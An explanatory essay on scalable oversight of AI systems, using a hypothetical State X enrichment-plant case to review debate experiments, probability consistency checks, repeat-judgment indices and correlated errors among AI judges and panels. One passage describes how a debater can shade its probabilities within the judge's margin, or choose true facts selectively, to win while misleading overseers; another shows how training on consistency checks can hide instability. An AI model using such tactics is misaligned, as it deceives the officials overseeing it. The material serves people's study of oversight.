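Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with other methods in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone. Results were mixed on mathematics, logic and other tasks where everyone had the same information. Debate seems good at passing on facts that a judge can recognise as genuine, but less reliable when the judge can't do the reasoning a task requires.

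In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19 and climate change. Participants judged claims on these subjects after hearing either two AI systems argue opposite sides or a single AI adviser. Their judgments were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate. Debate helped people with mainstream views more than sceptics, so a minister who has already made up his mind about State X might benefit less than one who has not.

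In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed when the judge is much weaker than the system it supervises. They measured the gap on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against the weaker player. At a 400-point gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. Even debate would fail about half the time, so a government could not rely on it.

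In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address the problem of hidden mistakes with a debate in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other gives each part a probability, so the second system does not have to find the single false step. They prove that honest debaters can succeed if small changes in these probabilities do not change the answer. The State X table may not meet this condition, since raising one number from 0.1 to 0.3 shifted the evidence from favouring a plant to slightly favouring a factory.

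### A correct verdict from a biased debate

Even when the right side wins, the debate can mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a form of debate in which one system states a probability at each step of a long argument and the other can stop it to challenge a step. The judge then estimates the probability at that step from repeated samples, which could be human judgments, and rules against the first system if its stated probability is too far from the estimate. The judge has to allow some margin because the estimate is inexact.

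Within that margin, the first system can shade its figures and still win. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that it can use the shading to convey information about a matter the judge was never asked to decide. Doubling the size of the shading roughly quadruples the information conveyed, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A bias too small to make the system lose a challenge at any one step can therefore have a large effect over a long debate.

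In other words, a debater who says only true things still chooses which ones to say. Suppose State X really does have a plant, and the system arguing that it does wins the debate. It might have won by citing facts that also make sabotage look easy, while leaving out equally good evidence that would have drawn attention to the town next door. The ministers would be right about the plant but have a distorted view of what to do. The result applies to an idealised debate and doesn't show how often real models would behave this way.

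As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the second system look for errors that persist over many rounds, rather than only for one large error. This makes it harder to shade the truth but gives the judge more work. Officials could use a simple version of this by asking the losing side which true facts the winner left out.

### When the better argument wins

The better argument is most likely to win when the dispute comes down to something the judge can check, such as a genuine quotation or a page in a catalogue. The honest side must also be able to find the flaw, and the two sides should be about equally skilled. These conditions held fairly well in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. But in 1976, the evidence about Soviet aims was open to several readings, one team was far better at arguing, and the judges could not check the conclusions for years.

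State X falls between the two. Officials can check whether bottling factories buy the parts, but not how often a government hiding an enrichment plant would leave the gate unguarded. A persuasive system could lower their estimate of that frequency from 0.4 to 0.2 with a few well-chosen examples, which alone would cut the probability of a plant from 40% to 25%. Officials should ask both systems for the past cases behind such estimates and treat any estimate without them as a guess.

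If the debaters are copies of one model and share a false belief about how centrifuge plants look from the air, neither side has the better argument. The debater arguing for the factory will not challenge that belief, so the judge will hear them argue only about other points.

### Asking an AI to fill in the table

An AI system could also carry out ACH. It would not get bored partway through the table, and software could do the arithmetic without errors. Few researchers have published tests that compare a model's completed ACH table with a known answer, so the case for using AI this way rests mostly on related work.

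In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues tested how well models update on new evidence. The models recommended flights to a user over several rounds and had to learn the user's preferences from each choice. They improved much less with new information than Bayes's rule would allow, and less than people did. After the researchers trained them to imitate a program that followed the rule, the models did better, including on tasks outside the training. This suggests that models need to be tested on weighing evidence itself, even if they can recite Bayes's rule.

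The tribe exercise would make a good test. The researchers published the correct answer with the exercise, so a government should change the names and numbers in case the model has seen the answer. The government could then check whether the model uses the population shares, whether its answer changes when the rows are reordered, and whether its conclusion follows from its table. Analysts in the British trial often failed to use the population shares, and their conclusions often didn't follow from their tables. A good score would still be weak evidence that the model can analyze State X, where nobody supplies the explanations or the percentages.

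The system may also decide on 90% first and then fill in a table to match. Officials can make this harder by asking about each cell in a separate session, without mentioning the AI's report or the other evidence, and then doing the multiplication themselves. For example, they might ask how often an ordinary factory of this size orders such parts. If the answers matched the table above, the result would be 40%. To justify 90%, the system would need more evidence, independent of the three items, that was 13.5 times as likely with a plant as without one.

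## Checking whether the probabilities are consistent

Officials who ask the State X system several related questions can compare its answers with one another, even though they cannot compare any of them with the truth. Probabilities must obey mathematical rules, and if a set of them breaks those rules, at least one is wrong. Finding such a conflict takes arithmetic but no knowledge of centrifuges, so a reviewer can look for one even when she lacks the expertise to judge the answers themselves.

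### Rules that probabilities must obey

The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, and so must those of any list of explanations that covers every possibility without overlap. If the site can only be an enrichment plant, a pump factory or a warehouse, those three probabilities must total 100%.

A specific claim cannot be more likely than a broader claim that includes it. If the system gives a 90% probability that State X is secretly enriching uranium in a plant at the named site, but an 85% probability that it is doing so anywhere in the country, the system has made a mistake.

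Probabilities must also change with new evidence as Bayes's rule requires. Suppose the system would give a 20% probability that there is a plant without the evidence of the intercepted order for parts, and rates the order as six times as likely if there is a plant as if there isn't. Adding the order should raise the probability to 60%. If the system reports 90% with no other evidence, its answers are inconsistent.

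The same reasoning applies to evidence that has not arrived yet. Suppose the system estimates a 60% chance that a new satellite pass will show waste heat from the building. Finding heat would raise its probability of a plant to 95%, and finding none would lower it to 60%. Its probability today should be the weighted average of the two, 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%. If it reports 90% today, its probabilities are inconsistent, because 90% is higher than the average it expects after the pass.

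### Betting against the system

Suppose officials ask the State X system two questions in separate sessions, and it gives a probability of 0.90 that there is a plant and 0.25 that there is no plant. We can measure the conflict by imagining that the system must buy or sell any bet at a price equal to its stated probability. An opponent sells it a bet that pays 1 if there is a plant, for 0.90, and a bet that pays 1 if there is no plant, for 0.25. He collects 1.15 and pays out exactly 1, so he gains 0.15 whatever inspectors find. If the two probabilities had added to less than 1, he could have made a certain profit by buying both bets instead.

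The opponent's profit proves that the two answers cannot both be right, but not which one is wrong. A 25% chance of no plant implies a 75% chance of a plant, so the government has in effect received two estimates, 75% and 90%. These differ more than they may seem to, because moving from 20% to 75% requires a likelihood ratio of 12, while moving from 20% to 90% requires 36.

Statisticians can replace the two answers with the nearest consistent pair, the one that adds up to 1 and has the smallest total squared change from the originals. Here the correction subtracts half of the 0.15 excess from each answer, giving 0.825 and 0.175. The same method works for longer lists. If an analyst gives four explanations 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the correction lowers each by 5 points.

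This correction is mathematically guaranteed to reduce the total squared error of the two answers, whether or not there is a plant. If there is a plant, the total falls from 0.0725 to 0.0613, and if there is none, it falls from 1.3725 to 1.3613. The improvement is tiny compared with the difference between being right and being wrong about the plant. One of the two answers can also get worse. If there is a plant, the original 0.90 was closer to the truth than the corrected 0.825.

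### Inconsistency among analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the 50 analysts gave in the British trial of ACH. The analysts estimated the probability that the captured man belonged to each of the four tribes. They also estimated the probability that he was friendly (two of the tribes) and the probability that he was hostile (the other two).

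| | Without ACH | With ACH | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total for the four tribes | 154% | 177% | 100% |
| Average total for friendly and hostile | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Average error per tribe | 21 points | 26 points | 0 |

On average, the analysts' answers about friendly and hostile were almost consistent, but the probabilities they gave the individual tribes added up to much more than the probability they gave the whole. A reviewer who had only compared a claim with its denial would have found little wrong. Officials in State X should therefore also ask separately about each specific thing the building might be.

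The ACH group did worse on the tribe totals and accuracy, but with so few people these differences could be due to chance. Totals that did not add up to 100% accounted for 73% of the ACH group's error and 50% of the other group's, a difference less likely to be due to chance. ACH did help analysts recognise which clues were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. However, their probabilities were no better.

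Correcting each analyst's answers to the nearest consistent set worked better than training them. It cut the average error from 23 points to 15, an improvement of about one standard deviation. When Mandel and colleagues averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points. Averaging the answers of as few as three analysts gave most of the benefit.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because correction also cut the error of randomly generated numbers, from 33 points to 21, by stopping them from adding up to far too much. Subtracting the same amount from every tribe's probability usually leaves the tribes in the same order, so an analyst who had ranked the wrong tribe as most likely would usually still do so after correction. The analysts' order was poor, since shuffling each analyst's own probabilities among the tribes would have raised the average error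 by only about 3 points. Averaging several analysts' probabilities did improve the order, which averaging random numbers could not do.

### Whether consistent people are better judges

The correct answer in the tribe exercise came from Bayes's rule, so the exercise favored people who followed the rules of probability. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues tested 58 students on facts instead. For each of 60 topics, the students gave probabilities for four related statements, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Adjusting each student's probabilities to be consistent with one another made the probabilities more accurate. Giving more weight to the more consistent students made the group's average more accurate still.

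That kind of weighting did not help in the tribe exercise. Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the 2013 data in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2024) and suggest why consistency can matter in different ways. On a question of fact, someone who knows that Armstrong was first will tend to respond to all four statements consistently, so consistency is a clue to who knows the answer. But in the tribe exercise, everyone had the same information.

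They also found that consistency on one task was of limited use in predicting accuracy on another. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found somewhat differently that the best forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament were also more consistent on unrelated problems. Elite forecasters may well be more consistent than average as a group, even if consistency is a poor way to choose between two particular people. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) has since introduced a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. For State X, officials would learn more from the system's consistency about this site than from its score on a general test.

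Collins and colleagues conclude that consistency is a less useful guide when the way of asking makes it easy to achieve. If officials ask the State X system for the probability of a plant and the probability of no plant in the same conversation, it can subtract its first answer from 100% to get the second. They should ask the two questions in separate sessions and word them differently.

### Early tests of AI systems

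*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. No person can say exactly how good a complicated position is, but even a beginner knows that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared the program's evaluations before and after these changes, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions. In one, a rotation raised White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%.

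A program can therefore be superhuman overall and still make mistakes that a novice can recognise. The mistakes were rare, so a reviewer who tried a few positions would probably have found none. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with an algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions, it found up to 40 times as many large failures. Quadrupling the program's calculation for each position only halved the number of failures.

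They also tested language models on forecasts. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 points in 11% of cases, compared with 53% for the older GPT-3.5. On a harder check of whether conditional probabilities followed Bayes's rule, GPT-4 had large violations in 59% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 69%. In a test with reworded questions, random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the large violations.

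The approach also works for decisions without probabilities. In about 5% of cases, GPT-3.5 refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Officials could ask the State X system to recommend a response to two versions of the evidence, one strictly more alarming than the other. All these language models are old, but the tests are easy to repeat with newer ones.

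### Comparing betting profit with accuracy

A difference of ten points matters more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Moving from 50% to 60% changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 2, while moving from 89% to 99% changes them from about 8 to 1 to 99 to 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore used a different betting game from the one above. An opponent who changes the probability of a claim from p to q earns log q − log p if the claim is true, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The inconsistency score is the largest profit he can guarantee himself whatever happens. If a model gives probability a to a claim and b to its denial, the score is

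−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For State X, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.25, the score is about 0.041. The researchers counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for a pair of answers of 50% and 60%. The opponent's best bets also give a corrected probability, about 0.84 for the plant. Another common correction divides each original answer by their total, 1.15, and gives 0.78. Both methods produce consistent probabilities, so officials cannot choose between them on consistency alone.

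Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to models from several companies, then compared the models' inconsistency scores with their accuracy on questions whose answers were known by then. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. A correlation near 1 in the table means less consistent models were also less accurate. The last row replaces inconsistency with the models' error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

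| Measure compared with forecasting error | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its denial add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities in the table was one of the two best guides to accuracy. The other was a longer version with three claims instead of two, which had correlations of 0.78 and 0.75. For State X, officials could ask how likely it is that a plant exists, how likely it is to be producing enriched uranium already if it does exist, and how likely it is that both are true. Answers of 90%, 50% and 60% would conflict, because the last should be 45%. The simple check on denials was unreliable, and on the news questions the models that did worse on it were somewhat more accurate.

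The combined betting score was only slightly better than MMLU at predicting accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that better models may simply do well on everything, including consistency. Their other measure of inconsistency, which compares each conflict with the random variation expected from a sound forecaster, correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.85 and 0.66. Both results come from a small group of models, and the researchers excluded those that forecast worse than someone who always answers 50%.

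Even if inconsistency goes with inaccuracy, removing it may not make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer several related questions, then corrected its answers with the betting method. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. This result is compatible with the guarantee described earlier, which covers a whole set of answers, because the researchers kept only the corrected answer to the original question. If a model answers "Will there be no plant?" less accurately than "Will there be a plant?", combining the two answers can make the better one worse.

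### Answers that are possible but implausible

The company FutureSearch evaluated its own forecasting agents, which are AI systems that search for and read documents before they answer. *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that agents built on leading models rarely break the basic rules outright, so FutureSearch looked for answers that obey the rules but do not make sense together.

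Suppose an agent gives 8% to a Russian invasion of some European country other than Ukraine and 7% to an invasion of Austria. The second probability is lower than the first, as it should be, but together they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it will invade Austria, which is absurd. FutureSearch had a model look for such problems among related forecasts and change the probabilities to remove them, then measured how far the model had moved each agent's forecasts on average.

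Across nine agents and 1,430 questions, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. The agent using Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate and needed the least correction (0.96 percentage points per question), while the one using Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate and needed the most (2.04 points). The corrections improved all nine agents' Brier scores, but only by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and five of the gains could have been due to chance. Opus 5's training ended close to the dates of the questions, so its training data might have included some of the answers, although the company looked for signs of this and found none.

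These results are promising but do not show that consistency alone predicts accuracy. Recognising that Austria is an unlikely target takes knowledge of the world, which the correcting model supplied in this test. The size of its corrections may partly reflect how far each agent's forecasts were from a good forecaster's. A government checking a superhuman system may have no equally good model to make the corrections.

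Officials can still look for implausible combinations of probabilities themselves. If the State X system gives 90% to a plant at the named site and 91% to secret enrichment anywhere in the country, those figures imply that if the named site has no plant, there is only a 10% chance of a secret plant elsewhere. That could be reasonable if all the evidence concerns this building, but it would be strange if much of the evidence is that State X has been buying uranium, which could go to any site.

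### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also use consistency to train a model when they have no correct answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) started with pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to act as assistants. They gave a model thousands of questions without answers, such as whether a solution to a maths problem was correct.

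Their program first assigns random answers to about eight questions. It then picks another question, finds the answer the model considers most likely given the answers so far, and fixes any contradictions, such as two different solutions to one problem both marked correct. It keeps the new set if the model can better predict each answer from the others, after a penalty for any remaining contradictions. Sometimes it keeps a slightly worse set so it doesn't get stuck. It can also change earlier answers. The researchers then train the model on the finished set.

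Models trained this way did surprisingly well. They judged solutions to school maths problems correctly 77% of the time, compared with 78% for models trained on the correct answers. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 91% and 92%. When choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, models trained this way agreed with a panel of people 68% of the time, compared with 65.5% for models trained on individual people's choices.

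Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Wen and colleagues asked five people to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, when guessing would have given 50%. They had presumably followed a stable but not very accurate idea of how men write. A model trained by the new method reached 80%.

The method can also pick out the wrong idea. In another experiment, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing led the model to this rule, and it did no better than chance. A model asked whether State X has a plant might similarly give answers that match what intelligence reports usually conclude, because that pattern could be more prominent in its training data than what inspectors later found. Its answers would be consistent with each other but could still be wrong.

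Without the logical rules, the method could often reach equally good results, though it more often gave every question the same answer. Most of the improvement came from choosing answers that the model could predict from one another, which draws on what it learned in pretraining. This may explain why the method raised accuracy and the betting correction did not.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. A large model can learn a few known answers perfectly and still answer new questions badly, because many different patterns fit the known answers. Training for coherence favours the pattern with the highest overall probability under the pretrained model. This is sensible if what the model learned in pretraining resembles the world. That is doubtful for secret enrichment plants, because the public record mostly describes plants that someone discovered.

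### What passing a check is worth

A system that answers 50% to every question about whether something will happen is useless, but it passes the check on denials. It also gives the same answer however officials word the question, and it never predicts that new evidence will change its answer. A better system can be consistent but wrong in less obvious ways. If the State X system mistakes cooling equipment for a centrifuge hall, it may give 90% to a plant, 10% to no plant and matching probabilities to everything that follows from them, so comparing its answers with one another won't reveal the mistake.

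Passing consistency checks may still be weak evidence that a system is reliable, as long as unreliable systems fail more often. Suppose 95% of reliable systems and 60% of unreliable ones pass a set of checks, and officials initially think a system is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A pass raises the probability that it is reliable from 50% to only 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

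Training can destroy this difference. If developers reward consistency on these checks until 95% of unreliable systems pass too, the probability that a system is reliable stays at 50% whether it passes or fails. This is an example of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen to consistency scores used in training.

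In the State X case, for example, the original system gave a probability of 0.90 that there was a plant and 0.25 that there was not, because the wording of the question changed its estimate. Training could teach it to answer the second question by estimating the probability of a plant and subtracting it from 1. Its answers would then be 0.90 and 0.10, which are consistent, but it would have learned nothing about the building, and officials would no longer see that its estimate had been unstable.

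Officials should therefore ask the developer which checks it used in training and keep other checks secret. Paleka and colleagues suggest having another AI system look for questions on which the model is likely to contradict itself, which could produce new checks faster than people can write them. If officials correct the State X answers to 0.825 and 0.175, they should also keep the original 0.90 and 0.25 on file. The corrected pair adds up to 1, so a later reader who sees only that pair cannot tell that the system's original answers conflicted.

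## Measuring agreement between analysts and between AI models

Officials who doubt the State X system's 90% figure could ask an analyst to study the same photographs and trade records. If the analyst says 30%, at most one of the two figures can be a good reading of the evidence. Agencies have formal ways of settling such disagreements, but even an unsettled one gives officials a reason not to rely on either figure.

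If the second analyst also says 90%, officials may overestimate how much the agreement shows. The two may agree because the evidence clearly points to a plant, or because they took the same course and read the same earlier assessment. Their agreement is strong evidence only if the second analyst would probably have disagreed had the first been wrong.

### Asking the same judge twice

Officials can also ask the same analyst the same question twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten her first answer. If she says 90% in March and 50% in May on the same evidence, officials have little reason to trust either figure.

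Researchers have done more of this work with other experts than with intelligence analysts. In a study published in 2012, Bradford Ulery and colleagues had 72 fingerprint examiners each compare 25 pairs of prints that they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions. They had made four false identifications the first time and repeated none, but they repeated 30% of their false exclusions. Asking someone the same question twice therefore catches occasional slips but misses mistakes that the person makes every time.

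The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, also takes into account whether a judge can tell cases apart. It needs no correct answers:

CWS = variation between different cases / variation between repeats of the same case

Suppose two AI systems each give the probability of a plant at three sites, twice per site.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 88%, 92% | 48%, 52% | 8%, 12% | 400 |
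| System B | 60%, 80% | 40%, 60% | 20%, 40% | 4 |

System A's averages for the three sites are 90, 50 and 10, which have a variance of 1,600. Multiplying this by the two repeats gives 3,200. The variance between repeats of one site is 8, so dividing 3,200 by 8 gives 400. A system that answered 50% every time would get no credit, because its answers would not differ between sites.

But System A would also score 400 if the only plant were at Site 3. It might be judging sites by the size of their car parks, which it can measure very consistently. David Weiss and James Shanteau, the psychologists who introduced the index in 2003, therefore consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

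The CWS index has done moderately well where researchers could measure performance directly. Among twelve experienced golfers putting at a target, ranking by CWS correlated 0.68 with ranking by accuracy, and among twenty students doing hard mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. In simulated air traffic control, CWS fell when controllers had to handle more aircraft, and it kept rising with training after their accident counts had stopped improving. In the golf experiment, however, a golfer's closeness to the group's average shots was a better guide to accuracy than CWS, with a correlation of 0.89. Agreement with others can be very informative when most of the group is competent and nobody is copying.

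An AI system can appear more consistent than it is. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, but users can turn this randomness almost off. The model will then give nearly the same answer every time, which would make its CWS very high. Officials should therefore change the order of the documents between repeats.

### What five reports are worth

Suppose officials receive five reports that State X has a plant, and each has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, officials can multiply the ratios:

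odds = (20/80) × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, or 99.6%.

If all five pages repeat one original source, only one ratio of 4 counts, and the probability is 50% instead of near certainty.

Even a small chance that reports share an origin weakens the evidence from their agreement. Suppose each report is positive 80% of the time if there is a plant and 20% of the time if there isn't, and officials think there is a 10% chance that all five reports come from one origin. Without a plant, five independent reports would all be positive about three times in 10,000, but five reports from one origin would all be positive 20% of the time. Allowing for that 10% chance, five positive reports are only about 18 times as likely with a plant as without one. If the probability of a plant was 20% before the reports, it rises to 82%, instead of the 99.6% it would reach if the reports were certain to be independent.

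Between complete independence and complete copying, statisticians summarise a group by its effective number of judges. If n judges make errors of similar size and the errors of any two have correlation r, averaging their estimates reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, since the number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, or 1.25 in this case. A similar limit may explain why Mandel and colleagues found that averaging three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging fifty.

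The correlation in this formula is between errors, not between scores. When trained people graded intelligence reports against ICD 203, a high correlation between their scores counted as a success because the reports differed in quality. A reviewer who sees only that five judges agree about State X cannot tell whether they agree because they are right or because they share a mistake, so she needs to check their judgments on cases with known answers.

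### Circular reporting

Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one claim reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like several claims. Suppose the engineer tells a British officer about the pumps. Britain sends a report to France and the United States without naming him. France then repeats the claim in its own report to the United States. An American analyst now has a British report and a French report that agree. Services hide their sources even from allies, so she can't easily tell that both reports come from one man.

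Something similar happened with the claim that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA issued three reports on the deal, based on information from a foreign intelligence service. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome what looked like the paperwork for the sale. An analyst could have taken the papers as confirmation of the three reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency announced in March 2003 that the papers were forgeries, and US investigators later concluded that the earlier reports had drawn on the same forgeries.

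AI systems could make this problem worse. If an analyst saves the State X system's claim in a shared database, a second AI system may find it and cite it as evidence for a plant. Two honest systems would also agree if both had read the same forged order for centrifuge parts. Officials should trace every claim back to the person or sensor that first produced it, and count those original sources instead of the reports.

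### How often AI models make the same mistake

AI models can share errors without reading each other's work, because companies train them on much of the same text in similar ways. Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error, since two models that are both right will give the same answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one set of 71 models, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

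*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a test of more than 12,000 questions in which all 37 models answered the same 160 incorrectly. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

Newer models still have this problem. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. A government that keeps only the majority answer on State X would lose any correct minority answer.

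### AI judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also affect AI systems that grade other AI systems. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how much they agree beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is needed because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives every option.

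Nine models then judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing the solutions. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this is reasonable, because accurate models resemble each other and deserve good marks. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Meta model's, although the small Qwen model had been right less often on a multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for Meta's model).

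Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They warn that people may rely more on AI judges as those judges become less independent. All the models are now old, and the similarity scores came from multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than an intelligence assessment.

A judge's mistakes can also make it underrate a better system. Kim and colleagues graded models against other models' answers, and each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that wrongly treats certain cooling equipment as proof that a site is a centrifuge hall will mark the same mistake as correct and the right answer as wrong. This is a serious problem for using a weaker, trusted AI to grade a superhuman one.

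### Panels of AI judges

Several groups have applied the formula for the effective number of judges to panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions that checked labels for online shopping.

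| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two sets of instructions (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Shopping labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's experiment, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimity was still useful, because the panel was wrong 37% of the time when its members disagreed. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the apparent errors on ambiguous sentences may have been defensible. But the effective number of independent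 judges was still only 2.7 on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would count as four to six independent ones, although this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

Using models from different companies makes their judgments less independent than one might expect. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

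Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A less accurate judge can therefore be worth adding if it makes different mistakes, but a government would have to test this on questions like its own.

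Forecasting is closer to the State X problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. On average, all three overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. If current models have the same tendency, three of them could easily agree that an enrichment plant exists when it doesn't.

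The 0.77 overstates how much the models think alike, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters who have never met both answer about 50% to every question, each will be off by about 50 points in the same direction every time. Their errors will have a correlation close to 1, even though all they share is a lack of knowledge. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research and may not be comparable.

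To measure the correlation for State X, the government would need cases where the answer is already known. Kohli's estimate became stable after about 200 questions, and inspectors have visited far fewer suspected plants than that.

### Peer prediction

Some researchers hope to learn more from several judges through peer prediction, which asks each judge to predict what the others will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, introduces the method with a puzzle about how many times a coin with a radius of 1 turns as it rolls once around a fixed coin with a radius of 3. The answer is four, but most people say three because the larger coin's edge is three times as long. They miss the extra turn that comes from travelling around the circle.

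If the answer to a geometry question is four but people often say three, someone who knows the right answer can usually guess that others will say three, while those who say three expect everyone else to agree with them. A person who knew no geometry could therefore identify the expert by asking everyone for an answer and a prediction of another person's answer. In the simplest version, Alice ranks above Bob if she predicts his answer correctly and he fails to predict hers.

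The method assumes that both people answer honestly, start from the same beliefs and update them perfectly on what they learn. Without those assumptions, it can favor someone who is wrong. A man who wrongly believes that the coin turns five times, and knows that most people say three, passes the test as well as the expert does. An AI system that gave a 90% probability to a plant in State X, and correctly predicted that human analysts would say 20%, might know something they don't or might have an odd theory.

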